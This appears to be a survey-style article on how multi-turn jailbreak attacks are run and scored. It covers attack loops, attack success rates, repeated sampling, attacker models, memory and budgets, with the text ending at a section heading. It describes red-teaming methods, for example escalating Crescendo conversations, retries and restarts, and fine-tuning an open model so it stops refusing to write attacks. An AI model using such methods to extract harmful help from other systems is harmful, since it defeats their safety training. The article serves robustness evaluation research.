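# Reference attacker configurations for comparing multi-turn jailbreak robustness across studies

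## How an automated attacker measures robustness, and when two measurements can be compared

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Much of the early research looked for single messages that did this. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the request over a conversation. Each message can look innocent by itself, and the model's earlier replies become part of the context for the next message. A model's robustness is its ability to keep refusing despite such attempts.

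Testing robustness by hand is slow and hard to repeat, so researchers have automated it. One language model, the attacker, writes messages to another, the target. A judge, often a third model, decides whether the target's reply amounts to harmful help. Researchers run this on a list of harmful requests and report the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of requests that the attacker got the target to fulfill. The ASR depends on the target, but also on which model played the attacker, what instructions it had, how many tries it got and when it had to stop. Studies differ on all of these, so two papers can correctly report ASRs of 30% and 80% for the same target.

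### One conversation, counted several ways

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) introduces a harmless stand-in for dangerous output, counting a reply as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". Its purpose was to provide a clean test for defences, but it also shows what an automated attack consists of.

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to write "purple", and a tester wants to know how well the training holds. The chatbot is the target. Each forbidden request in the test set is called a behaviour, and here the behaviour is getting the chatbot to write "purple". The judge is a simple text search for the word. The attacker model receives the behaviour, some general instructions and a limit on its effort.

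The attacker opens with a question about painting, and the target replies with advice on brushes. That message and its reply make one turn. The attacker then asks what red and blue give when mixed, and the target answers that they give something in between. (A model trained by Kim and colleagues gave nearly the same evasive answer.) The judge reports no success, so the attacker deletes its last question, keeps the exchange about painting, and asks about ripe aubergines instead. This is a retry. The target calls them dark. The attacker then abandons the whole conversation and begins a new one about gardens. This is a restart. In the second turn of the new conversation, the target describes lavender as purple, the judge reports a success, and the attack stops.

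The successful conversation has two turns, but the target generated five replies, so the attack used five interactions, or target calls, including one retry and one restart. One paper could report this run as success "within two turns" and another as success "within five queries". With a budget of four target calls, the same attacker would have failed against the same target.

The tester repeats the exercise for twenty forbidden colour words, the attacker gets eight of them, and the ASR is 40%. The wasted replies leave no trace in that number, because ASR counts behaviours and not messages. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual definition like this, for $n$ behaviours and at most $K$ replies to each:

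$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is the behaviour, $y_{it}$ is the target's reply on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success. The bracket equals 1 if at least one reply succeeded and 0 if none did. $K_i$ can be smaller than $K$ because an attack usually stops once it succeeds.

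### The attack loop

The purple run followed a procedure that published attacks share, and Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, give it a convenient notation. Their benchmark rebuilds five published multi-turn attacks out of interchangeable parts. The attacker works from outside, with no view of the target's weights, system prompt or safety filters. It sends text and reads text. They write an attack as five modules:

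$$\mathcal{A} = (\mathcal{E}, \pi, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{U}, \mathcal{C})$$

These are the evaluation function $\mathcal{E}$, the strategy $\pi$, prompt generation $\mathcal{G}$, prompt refinement $\mathcal{U}$ and flow control $\mathcal{C}$. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the target, $x$ for the behaviour and $H_{t-1}$ for the conversation up to the previous turn, turn $t$ runs through four steps:

$$q_t \sim \mathcal{G}(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t}; \gamma)$$

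$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

$$e_t = \mathcal{E}(r_t, x)$$

$$a_t = \mathcal{C}(H_t, e_t)$$

In the first line, the generator writes a message $q_t$ based on the strategy, the behaviour, the history and the earlier evaluation scores $e_{<t}$. The strategy is general guidance for the conversation, such as "begin with everyday subjects that involve colour". The sign $\sim$ means that the language model samples the message at random, so a second run of the same attack will usually go differently. The setting $\gamma$ determines whether the attacker is offline or online. An offline attacker plans all its messages before the conversation starts and then sends them in order, while an online attacker writes each one after reading the last reply.

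In the second line, the target produces its reply $r_t$ based on the whole conversation. In the third, the evaluation function turns the reply into a signal, which can be a yes or no, a refusal flag, or a grade on a scale. In the fourth, flow control uses the history and the signal to pick an action $a_t$, which can be to advance to the next turn, retry the current one, restart, or terminate.

Refinement happens only when flow control selects a retry. The module then replaces the current message with a revised version, $q_t \leftarrow \mathcal{U}(q_t, e_t)$, and leaves the earlier conversation unchanged. In the purple example, the switch from mixing paints to aubergines was a refinement. Zhang and colleagues separate refinement from generation because it repairs a failed step rather than beginning a new one. They also use "restart" more broadly than the purple example does, to include rolling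 back to any earlier turn. This difference matters for record-keeping because a rollback keeps part of the context the attacker has built up, while a fresh conversation discards all of it.

The loop has two limits, one on the turns in a conversation and one on the interactions, which include every reply that a retry later discarded. A defensive filter may also rewrite the attacker's message before it reaches the model, or replace the model's reply before it reaches the attacker. The target under test is then the model together with its filters.

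Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, formalise the same process a little more generally. In their version an attacker may run several conversations at once and carry information between them. Success means that the judge's score $s_t$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ at some turn within the turn budget $N$:

$$\exists\, t \le N \ \text{ such that } \ s_t \ge \tau$$

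They also insist on distinguishing the judge from a deployed product's own monitor. The judge is there for the experiment, to measure whether the attack worked. A product's monitor, if it has one, watches conversations and steps in, so it is part of the defense the attacker faces. The evaluation function in the loop can also cause confusion, because it can both steer the attack, by determining when flow control retries, and supply the verdict that enters the ASR. A researcher can use different models for these two jobs.

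In the first equation, the message $q_t$ depends on $H_{t-1}$, which contains the target's replies, so an online attacker will send different messages to different targets even when every setting is the same. A researcher who wants identical messages for all targets needs a static attack set, a list of prompts written beforehand and sent regardless of the answers. With an online attacker, the researcher can fix only the rule that produces the messages, called the attacker configuration. It consists of the attacker's model, its instructions and settings, the feedback it sees, its budget and its stopping rule.

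### What the percentage is an estimate of

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics and measurement theory from the social sciences to examine what can be concluded from the score an automated attacker's loop produces. It starts with a hypothetical study in which a new jailbreak scores 0.65 and an older one 0.40 on the same system. The new method succeeded more often in this experiment, but the claim that it is the better method reaches beyond the experiment and also depends on what "better" means.

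Comparing attack success rates (ASRs) is like comparing survival rates in a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one, doctors care about these results mainly as evidence about future patients. The survival rate in the trial is an estimate of the survival rate in the population, which is called the estimand. When researchers compare two treatments, or two ASRs, they are using the estimates to compare the estimands.

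For a jailbreak test, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through a threat model with three components:

- The success criteria $s$ state which replies count as undesirable for a given request. They describe $s$ as an oracle, the verdict that a perfect judge would return. The actual judge is a stand-in for it, often a poor one.
- The distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of harmful requests that the result should speak for. The test set is a sample from it, or ought to be.
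- The conditions cover the constraints, resources and information under which the attacker works.

An aggregation rule, such as "one success is enough", then combines the verdicts on single replies into a verdict on each goal. Once these choices are fixed, the estimand is the probability that the attack succeeds on a goal drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.

The second component makes ASR ambiguous in the same way as an ordinary benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues compute their rates on 159 behaviours from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, so each behaviour moves the result by about 0.6 percentage points. A rate of 40% could describe those 159 requests or harmful requests in general. NIST, the US standards institute, makes this distinction for accuracy scores in its publication AI 800-3, which separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, shows that they need different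 estimation methods, and observes that evaluators may not make clear which they mean.

Chouldechova and colleagues then set out two requirements that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the two estimands. For example, it would not make sense to judge two drugs by comparing two-year survival on one with three-year survival on the other, however large the trial. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR must measure its estimand.

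A measurement can be invalid because of its requests or its judge. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that an earlier study had listed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. They also give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two targets, and the judge labels 80% of replies from either target correctly, yet the measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of true successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first target, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, so it undercounts successes on the first and overcounts them on the second.

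Chouldechova and colleagues state that standardising the experimental setup is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for comparison, because a test for toxic speech in English and one in French must differ in order to measure the same thing. They also give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any reply containing "hibiscus". A judge could apply this exact definition without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. A fixed attacker can contribute to coherence, but it does not correct a bad test set or a biased judge. Zhang and colleagues present their benchmark as a means of controlled comparison, not an absolute measure of safety.

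### 392 tries against one

The main case in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper comes from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an openly available model from Meta. The new method, Generation Exploitation, varied the decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, and left the attack prompt unchanged. The other, GCG, used optimisation to compute a string of text to append to the request. Huang and colleagues reported ASRs of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

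For Generation Exploitation, the researchers drew 8 replies under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge evaluated only that one. For GCG, they ran 500 optimisation steps and then drew a single reply. So the 0.89 for Generation Exploitation estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while the 0.31 for GCG estimates how often one reply succeeds.

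A short formula shows how much this alone can do. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, and

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If a target complies with a request in one of every 100 replies, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. The target will therefore almost certainly appear in the table as having failed on this request, even though it refuses 99 times out of 100.

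| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

If every request had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per reply, as in the top row, 392 replies would produce an ASR of about 0.32, the same ASR GCG reached with one reply.

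We can't tell from the reported numbers whether GCG is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more even comparison, in which GCG would also get 392 attempts, taken from the strings it produced on the way to step 500.

They also reran part of the experiment on the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models, drawing 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 under nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, where sampling is most random. But the rate of at least one success in 49 draws rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and over 49 draws even a small chance per draw gives a much larger chance of at least one success.

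Repeating a harmful request can get a model to comply, even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one reply each, none succeeded. With 100 replies each, a model-based judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and a rough check by hand put the figure at 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues got a success rate of 0.83 from the same model by sampling 50 replies at a high temperature to each of 160 unaltered requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study that used those requests had reached 0.88, though under a different judge. An attack that gets many attempts should have to beat plain repetition before anyone credits its success to its method.

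### Where the simple formula stops working

The formula takes a single value of $p$, but real test sets contain both easy and hard behaviours. Two targets can have the same one-shot ASR of 1% and very different ASRs after repeated attempts. If a target complies with every behaviour on 1% of attempts, its ASR after 392 attempts is 98%. If it always complies with one behaviour in a hundred and never with the rest, its ASR stays at 1%. Because the formula is concave in $p$, using the average $p$ overstates the ASR whenever behaviours differ in difficulty.

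Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by letting each behaviour have its own success probability and describing the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They write ASR@1 for the rate with one attempt per behaviour and ASR@N for the rate with $N$. For large $N$ they derive

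$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \simeq 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The fraction with the gamma function $\Gamma$ is a constant, so $\alpha$ determines how fast the ASR grows. When many behaviours have a success probability close to zero, $\alpha$ is small and the ASR grows slowly. Using 100 attempts per behaviour, the method predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a naive baseline. Growth rates also differ between attacks, so rankings can change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was ahead after one attempt was behind after 15 attempts.

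A second problem with applying the formula to multi-turn attacks is that it assumes independent attempts. Restarts are nearly independent if the attacker keeps no memory between them. Retries are not, because the attacker rewrites its message in response to the last failure, and later turns depend on everything before them. For multi-turn attacks, the formula is best treated as a warning about scale, not as a way to convert one paper's budget into another's.

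A paper could also sensibly report ASR under a stricter rule than "at least once." Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, count an attack as successful only if all $k$ evaluations come out harmful. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but a 0.1% chance of succeeding all ten times. In their experiments, moving from one required verdict to ten lowered ASR by 12 to 24 points. The drop vanished when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it reflects inconsistent judging more than unreliable jailbreaks.

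The choice of success measure depends on the threat being studied. Someone who wants one dangerous answer can keep asking, so the relevant measure is whether any of several attempts succeeds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST similarly concluded from its experiments on AI agent hijacking that testing attacks over multiple attempts may give more realistic results. If the attacker needs the attack to work every time, the stricter measure of whether all attempts succeed is more relevant. A single-attempt rate comes closest to what one try would achieve.

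### The attacker configuration is part of the conditions

The threat model lists the number of attempts under "conditions", and the rest of the attacker configuration belongs there too. Changing the attacker model, instructions, feedback, budget or stopping rule changes the conditions, and therefore the estimand. The new ASR measures a different quantity, so it should not be treated as a second, noisier measurement of the original one.

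*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) shows how much the measured success rate of a single named attack can vary with its configuration. The study tested PAIR, in which an attacker model revises its prompt after reading the target's replies, using each of the three instruction templates its inventors had published, for one, two or three rounds. The attacker model, the 100 behaviours and the judge stayed the same. On the target Mistral-7B, the nine configurations gave attack success rates from 17% to 69%, with a mean of about 40%. An attacker free to try all three templates for three rounds would have reached 88%. A success rate for PAIR on Mistral-7B is therefore ambiguous unless the template and number of rounds are specified.

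Their second target, the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, has a higher ASR than Mistral in each of the nine configurations, so on this evidence it is the weaker target. But if one paper reported Mistral's 69% under the strongest configuration and another reported Qwen's 28% under one of the one-round configurations, a reader comparing the two papers would conclude that Mistral is weaker, although every matched comparison shows the opposite.

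PAIR has fewer parts that can vary than a full multi-turn attack, in which all five modules in Zhang and colleagues' scheme can vary at once. They found that budgets and judges shift the reported rates considerably, and that when those are held fixed, the prompt generator accounts for most of the remaining variation. These findings support using a reference attacker, a configuration fixed in advance and run unchanged on every target, so that at least the attacker configuration is the same in every study that uses it.

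### Ranking targets, ranking attacks, judging defences

Researchers put ASR to three comparative uses, and each requires them to hold different things constant.

To rank targets, researchers vary the target and keep the attacker configuration, behaviours and success criteria constant. A reference attacker is well suited to this, but keeping its configuration constant takes more care than it seems. In a rewriting attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the target also rephrases the requests and checks for refusals, so changing the target also changes the attacker model. The ranking also holds only for the attacker that produced it. In Zhang and colleagues' results, GPT-5 is more robust than Claude Sonnet 4.5 under one attack and far less robust under another.

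To rank attacks, researchers instead fix the target, behaviours, judge and budget, and vary the rest of the attacker configuration. The budget is hard to equalise. With Vicuna, a small open model, as the target, Nguyen and colleagues first measured 64% for the rewriting attack, which had five parallel searches of up to five rounds, and 32% for a rival that got one reply. They then cut rewriting to one search and allowed the rival five replies, so that both had at most five candidates per behaviour. The scores became 16% and 66%. They point out that this change altered the structure of the search as well as its length. Attacks given equal numbers of replies can still use unequal amounts of computation, because some call other models besides the target.

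To judge a defence, researchers run the same underlying model with and without it. If the ASR falls under an unchanged attacker, the defence works against that attacker. People who deploy a defence usually also want to know whether it will hold against any attacker it might face. Kim and colleagues note that a defence should succeed against all attacks, so its success rate against any one of them is only an upper bound on its strength.

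Their purple experiments show how loose the bound can be. They trained a version of Vicuna to withstand a certain kind of attack string. The model then avoided the forbidden word in 100% of tests with fresh strings of that kind, but in none of the tests with new strings optimised against the defended model itself. Those attackers had full access to the model's weights and sent single messages, so the size of the drop may not carry over to conversations with a closed system. The bound still holds for any attacker, including a reference attacker.

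## Fixing the attacker model and its instructions

Like PAIR, the name Crescendo does not define the attacker. Crescendo is a multi-turn attack that opens with harmless questions and escalates step by step. Zhang and colleagues ran it against OpenAI's GPT-4o with at most ten target calls per behaviour and got an ASR of 79%. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang et al., 2026) allowed twenty calls against GPT-4o and reported 4% with one attacker model and 7% with another. Against the smaller Llama 3 8B, one paper reports 58% and the other 2% to 3%.

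The two papers used different judges, attacker models and selections of behaviours from HarmBench. Novikova and colleagues also wrote their own prompts for Crescendo with the help of a GPT model. Nobody can work out from the published numbers how much each difference contributed. A laboratory that wanted to test a new target with Crescendo would first have to choose which version of it to use.

### What a second laboratory needs to know

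To rerun someone else's attacker, a laboratory needs the exact model. "Qwen2.5" is not specific enough, because it refers to a family of open models from Alibaba, and attackers in current studies include versions with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Even the full model name may not be specific enough if someone has trained the model further. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B for multi-turn attacks. Its ASR, averaged over three targets and three test sets, was 29% before training, 72% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 85% after their own variant.

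A trained attacker's results also depend on which target it was trained against. The attacker trained against Qwen2.5-7B averaged 91% against that model and 42% against two others. Using it as the reference attacker would make Qwen2.5-7B look much weaker than the other two, partly because the attacker was trained against it. Training against two targets at once reduced this problem, with the resulting attacker averaging 86% on those targets and 90% on a third that was not used in training. Researchers who adopt a trained attacker as a fixed reference should therefore record its training targets.

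Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, is easier to overlook. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter attacker with the base weights compressed to 4 bits, then ran the finished model at 16 bits. A laboratory that ran it at 4 bits to fit it on a smaller machine would have a slightly different attacker.

The attacker's instructions include the system prompt, any sample attacks it contains, and any list of strategies. Some attacks have no fixed list because a language model invents new strategies for each behaviour. To repeat such an attack exactly, a laboratory would need the saved strategies as well as the prompt that produced them. The attacker may also consist of several models. In He et al.'s run of X-Teaming, a published multi-turn attack, GPT-4o planned the conversation and Qwen2.5-32B wrote the messages.

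What the attacker remembers can matter as much as its wording. After a retry, the target no longer has the failed exchange in its conversation, but the attacker may still know about it. Novikova and colleagues tested how much this helps, keeping the attacker model and the budget constant and allowing five runs per behaviour:

- An attacker that kept a short summary of what it had tried, and why it had failed, reached an ASR of 51%.
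- An attacker that read the raw conversation, with the failed exchanges deleted, reached 36%. This was no better than never taking a message back at all.
- When the second attacker also received the judge's explanation of each failure, it recovered to 48%.

So the memory rule alone was worth about 15 percentage points.

The last item to fix is the feedback the attacker receives. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker sees the target's replies but never the judge's scores. Novikova and colleagues' attacker works from a summary that includes the judge's risk score, from 0 to 100, and the reasons for it. When the attacker uses the judge's output in this way, replacing the judge will change the attacker's messages as well as the verdicts. The fine detail in these scores may not be worth that complication. On HarmBench, Novikova and colleagues found that a conversation was two to five times as likely to succeed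 later once its score had risen above the bottom fifth of the scale, but further increases had little predictive value.

### Attacker models in current studies

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *Not All Turns Matter*, re-ran eleven published attacks with equal numbers of target calls. The seven attacks that need an attacker model all used Qwen2.5-7B. Sharing one small model meant that none of them could win by having a more capable attacker, and using open weights kept providers' safety filters out of the experiment.

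*Not All Turns Matter* is less uniform. It used GPT-4o as the attacker or planner in four published multi-turn attacks, to get the best performance from them. It used Qwen2.5-7B for two single-message attacks, and a third attack, Siren, used an already trained version of the same model. The paper's own trained attacker averaged 85%, against 38% for the best of the four attacks that used GPT-4o. This is good evidence that a small trained model can beat a larger one that only follows instructions. But the model, the training and the method all changed together, so we can't attribute the gap to any one of them.

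| Study | Attacker model | Attacker temperature | What the attacker works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 1.2 in one experiment | Varies by attack |
| He and colleagues, *Fair ASR* | Qwen2.5-7B, then Mistral-7B | 0.7 | Varies by attack |
| He and colleagues, *Not All Turns Matter* | Own trained Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 | The conversation |
| Novikova and colleagues | Mistral Small, then Mistral Large | 0.5 | A summary with scores and reasons |
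| Owiredu-Ashley | Own fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B | 0.9 | The conversation, without scores |

The same weights will produce noticeably different conversations at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.2. Message length limits also differ, with Owiredu-Ashley's attacker allowed up to 512 tokens (word fragments) per message and the trained Qwen2.5-3B only 128.

### Replacing the attacker model

The cleanest test of how much the attacker model matters comes from *Fair ASR*, which repeated all its attacks with Mistral-7B, an open model of the same size, and left the targets, settings, judge and budget unchanged. The target reads each message without the earlier ones, so the results may not carry over fully to conversations.

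The ranking of attacks mostly held. On HarmBench, only the bottom two of the seven attacks swapped places, although AutoDAN, the one that rose, went from 28% to 49%. On JailbreakBench, another public collection of harmful requests, the best attack stayed at 99%, but Rainbow Teaming dropped from second to fourth as its average fell from 77% to 66%. Some movement would have happened anyway, since an attack that scrambles the text at random and needs no attacker model averaged 81% in one set of HarmBench runs and 78% in the other.

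Those figures are averages over five targets, and a reference attacker has to rank the targets themselves. Here the swap did more damage. Under PAIR, the results for two of the targets were:

| Test set | Attacker model | ASR on GPT-4o | ASR on Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 58% |
| JailbreakBench | Mistral-7B | 77% | 83% |
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5% | 74.5% |
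| HarmBench | Mistral-7B | 76.5% | 85% |

GPT-4o looks like the weaker target when Qwen is the attacker, and Llama looks weaker when Mistral is. The test sets have only 100 and 200 behaviours, so the smallest of these gaps could be chance, but the reversal appears on both sets. Two studies that ran PAIR with equally reasonable 7B attackers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which of these targets is safer.

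Choosing a more capable attacker does not reliably avoid this, because more capable models do not always attack better. Novikova and colleagues ran four multi-turn attacks with both Mistral Small and Mistral Large. Over five runs per behaviour on HarmBench, the larger model did better in 13 of 24 pairings of attack and target. It did better against five of the six targets with ActorAttack, but worse against all six with Crescendo. Most of the gaps are a few points on 90 behaviours, so no single one means much, but the pattern suggests that how well a model attacks depends on the instructions it gets.

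The smaller model with the paper's memory system also reached 37% against GPT-4o, while the larger model reached at most 16% with any of the three older attacks. The paper concludes that information matters more than capability. Its memory experiment is consistent with this, but its version of Crescendo scored very low, so the older attacks may not have been at full strength.

### Open weights or a commercial model

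A strong commercial model may refuse to act as the attacker because it has the same kind of safety training that researchers want to measure in the target. Owiredu-Ashley found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attack messages, so Owiredu-Ashley fine-tuned Meta's open Llama 3.1 70B on about 10,700 examples of attacks. This took around ten hours on one high-end GPU.

This removed most of the refusals. In the main experiment, which had 15 conversations of up to ten turns, the attacker still refused three times, each time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each refusal used up a turn in which Gemini received nothing. This counted in Gemini's favour, and Owiredu-Ashley warns against comparing Gemini's attack success rate directly with those of the other two targets.

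Another fault appeared in early trials of up to 30 turns. After about turn 15, the attacker began to copy the target's helpful tone, and it eventually thanked the target for its insights and dropped the harmful goal. Owiredu-Ashley calls this attacker drift and attributes it to training on single messages. For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley capped conversations at ten turns and instructed the attacker to stay on task. Researchers who don't read the attacker's messages could easily mistake drift for robustness in the target.

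The attacker's training data came partly from the same three public benchmarks as the test objectives, so the attacker may have been trained on the same behaviours it was later tested on. *Not All Turns Matter* avoided this overlap by training its attacker on one benchmark and testing it on three others.

Commercial models do not always refuse to act as attackers. In *Not All Turns Matter*, GPT-4o ran Crescendo and reached 64% against Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench. How often a commercial attacker refuses probably depends a good deal on how the instructions describe the job. But the provider can change that rate at any time by updating the model's safety training or filters. If the attacker starts to refuse more often, every target will seem to have become safer.

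Using a dated version of a model offers some protection against changes by the provider. *Fair ASR*, by He and colleagues, used dated versions of OpenAI's models but had to use whatever versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the providers were serving at the time. Those models were targets, but an attacker model accessed through a provider would have the same problem. A provider can also retire a version, after which no one can run that attacker again. Even while the version is available, a fixed random seed may not reproduce a run, as Novikova and colleagues caution about their own experiments.

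Open weights solve most of this, because anyone can store the files, verify that a copy is identical and run it years later with the same settings. The drawback is that the model becomes outdated. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, and Zhang and colleagues were using it in 2026 against much newer targets such as GPT-5. As targets improve, a fixed attacker will succeed less often, and once its success rate is close to zero on every target, researchers can no longer use it to rank them.

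But today's open attackers are weak largely because of the choices researchers make. Zhang and colleagues could have used one of the newer open models among their targets, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, as the attacker, and *Not All Turns Matter* shows how much training can improve even a 3B attacker. Open weights are the better choice for a reference attacker that should still work in several years. The case for a commercial model is stronger when researchers want to find out how badly a target can fail today and no one needs to repeat the test later.

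### Replacing the instructions

Zhang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment to the Mistral swap, keeping the attacker model constant and changing the rest of the attack. Qwen2.5-32B wrote and revised the messages in all their experiments. They started from Crescendo and replaced its prompt generation with that of each of the other four attacks in turn. They kept the best generator, did the same for prompt refinement, and then for flow control. The target was always GPT-4o, and each attack had at most five turns, three retries per turn and 20 interactions. (The winning parts together became a new attack, CrescendoX.)

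Crescendo's own generator performed best, and replacing it lowered the ASR substantially. Refinement and flow control made a moderate difference, so Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the variation to prompt generation. Because the same model wrote the prompts throughout, the variation must come from what the model was told to do and when. The two strongest generators, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, are also the only two that work online, reacting to the target's replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may explain their success.

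The experiment replaced one part at a time, so it covered only a small fraction of the 125 possible attacks (five options for each of three parts). A refinement method that works badly with Crescendo's generator might work well with another. Zhang and colleagues also had to simplify some parts to make them interchangeable. For instance, they limited the other generators to a single plan, although some of the original attacks make several and switch when one fails. This may have put those generators at a disadvantage to Crescendo's. GPT-4o was the only target, so the generators might rank differently against other models.

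To inform the instructions for a reference attacker, we can use a follow-up experiment in which Zhang and colleagues compared X-Teaming with Crescendo. X-Teaming has a model invent a pool of strategies and uses a different one in each run. Crescendo always uses the same strategy and relies on random sampling for variety. Zhang and colleagues gave both generators X-Teaming's refinement and flow control and ran each up to 15 times, dropping each behaviour once an attack on it had succeeded. Crescendo reached a high ASR within the first few runs, while X-Teaming climbed more slowly to about the same level.

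They also measured how similar in meaning the messages from different runs were, with higher scores indicating greater similarity. Against GPT-4o, the opening messages scored 0.81 for Crescendo and 0.77 for X-Teaming, so the pool did give more varied openings. Averaged over all turns, the scores were almost equal, at 0.815 and 0.809. They suggest that the conversations converge because they all lead to the same harmful request.

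This is convenient for anyone designing a reference attacker, because a single strategy is a short text that a laboratory can archive. This experiment suggests that it performs nearly as well as a generated pool over many runs. However, using a single strategy makes the sampling settings more important. Crescendo ran at a temperature of 1.2 here, and at zero the repeated runs would have been nearly identical and most of the extra attempts wasted. The choice of generator still matters when there are only a few runs per behaviour, because Crescendo reached similar results in fewer runs.

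### Whether fixing the model alone is enough

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran the five complete attacks with the same attacker model, the same cap on interactions and the same panel of three judges. Against GPT-4o, the ASR ranged from 18% for FITD to 67% for Crescendo. The attacks also differ in their control rules, so the instructions don't explain the entire gap. But the description "attacker: Qwen2.5-32B, at most ten interactions" would fit all five results.

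The order of the targets changed too. GPT-4o ranked as the weakest of four targets under Crescendo and the second strongest, behind GPT-5, under FITD. GPT-5 had the lowest ASR under all five attacks, so a large difference in robustness can persist when the instructions change, though smaller differences did not.

Fixing only the model is useful for comparing attacks, as in *Fair ASR*, but it helps very little in comparing targets across papers. Fixing only the instructions fails because, as the PAIR results show, a different 7B model given the same instructions can reverse the order of two targets. A reference attacker therefore has to fix the weights and the instructions together, along with the sampling settings, memory and feedback. A laboratory that later switches to a stronger attacker model will have a new reference attacker, and will need to rerun the old targets before comparing them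 with new ones.

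## Fixing the budget

Two laboratories can run the same attacker, with the same weights, instructions and memory, and report different success rates because one let it run longer. The usual labels don't specify how long it ran. In *Fair ASR*, "ASR@5" means the success rate within five target calls. In *Not All Turns Matter*, from the same group, it means the success rate over five conversations of up to five turns each, or up to 25 calls. Novikova and colleagues use it for five runs of up to 20 calls each, or up to 100 calls.

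### What a budget can limit

Researchers can limit at least eight quantities, and a limit on one leaves most of the others open.

| Unit | What it counts | What a limit on it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Messages and replies that stay in a conversation | Retries and restarts |
| Retries | Replacements of the last message | Turns and restarts |
| Restarts | New conversations for the same behaviour | The length of each conversation |
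| Target calls | All replies the target generates, including discarded ones | How the calls divide into conversations, and how much the attacker computes between them |
| Attacker calls | All outputs the attacker model generates | The size of the attacker model, and target calls that need no attacker |
| Tokens | Word fragments that the models read and write | The size of the models |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Arithmetic operations in running the models | How often the attacker contacts the target |
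| Money | Fees for model access and hardware | Everything else, at a rate that depends on current prices |

A limit on turns is the easiest to misread. When Zhang and colleagues ran X-Teaming with a generous budget, each conversation could have only five turns. But each turn allowed three retries after the first attempt, and the attack could restart with ten different strategies. That makes 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 possible target calls per behaviour, all within a limit of five turns. (A separate limit of 50 interactions stopped the attack well before that.)

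An attack can also use far fewer turns than its limit allows. *PsychJail* (2026) describes an attacker for conversations of up to five turns, trained with a reward that favours early success. Against each of its four targets, the median successful attack took one turn and the mean was between 1.2 and 1.4, so most successes needed only a single message.

Allowing retries assumes something about the attacker's access to the model as well as their effort. As Novikova and colleagues explain, a program that reaches a model through its API (the interface for software) sends the whole list of messages with every call, which lets the attacker delete a failed exchange. A chat product that stores the conversation on its own servers may not allow this, so an attack with three retries per turn may have no equivalent there.

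### Twenty target calls, used three ways

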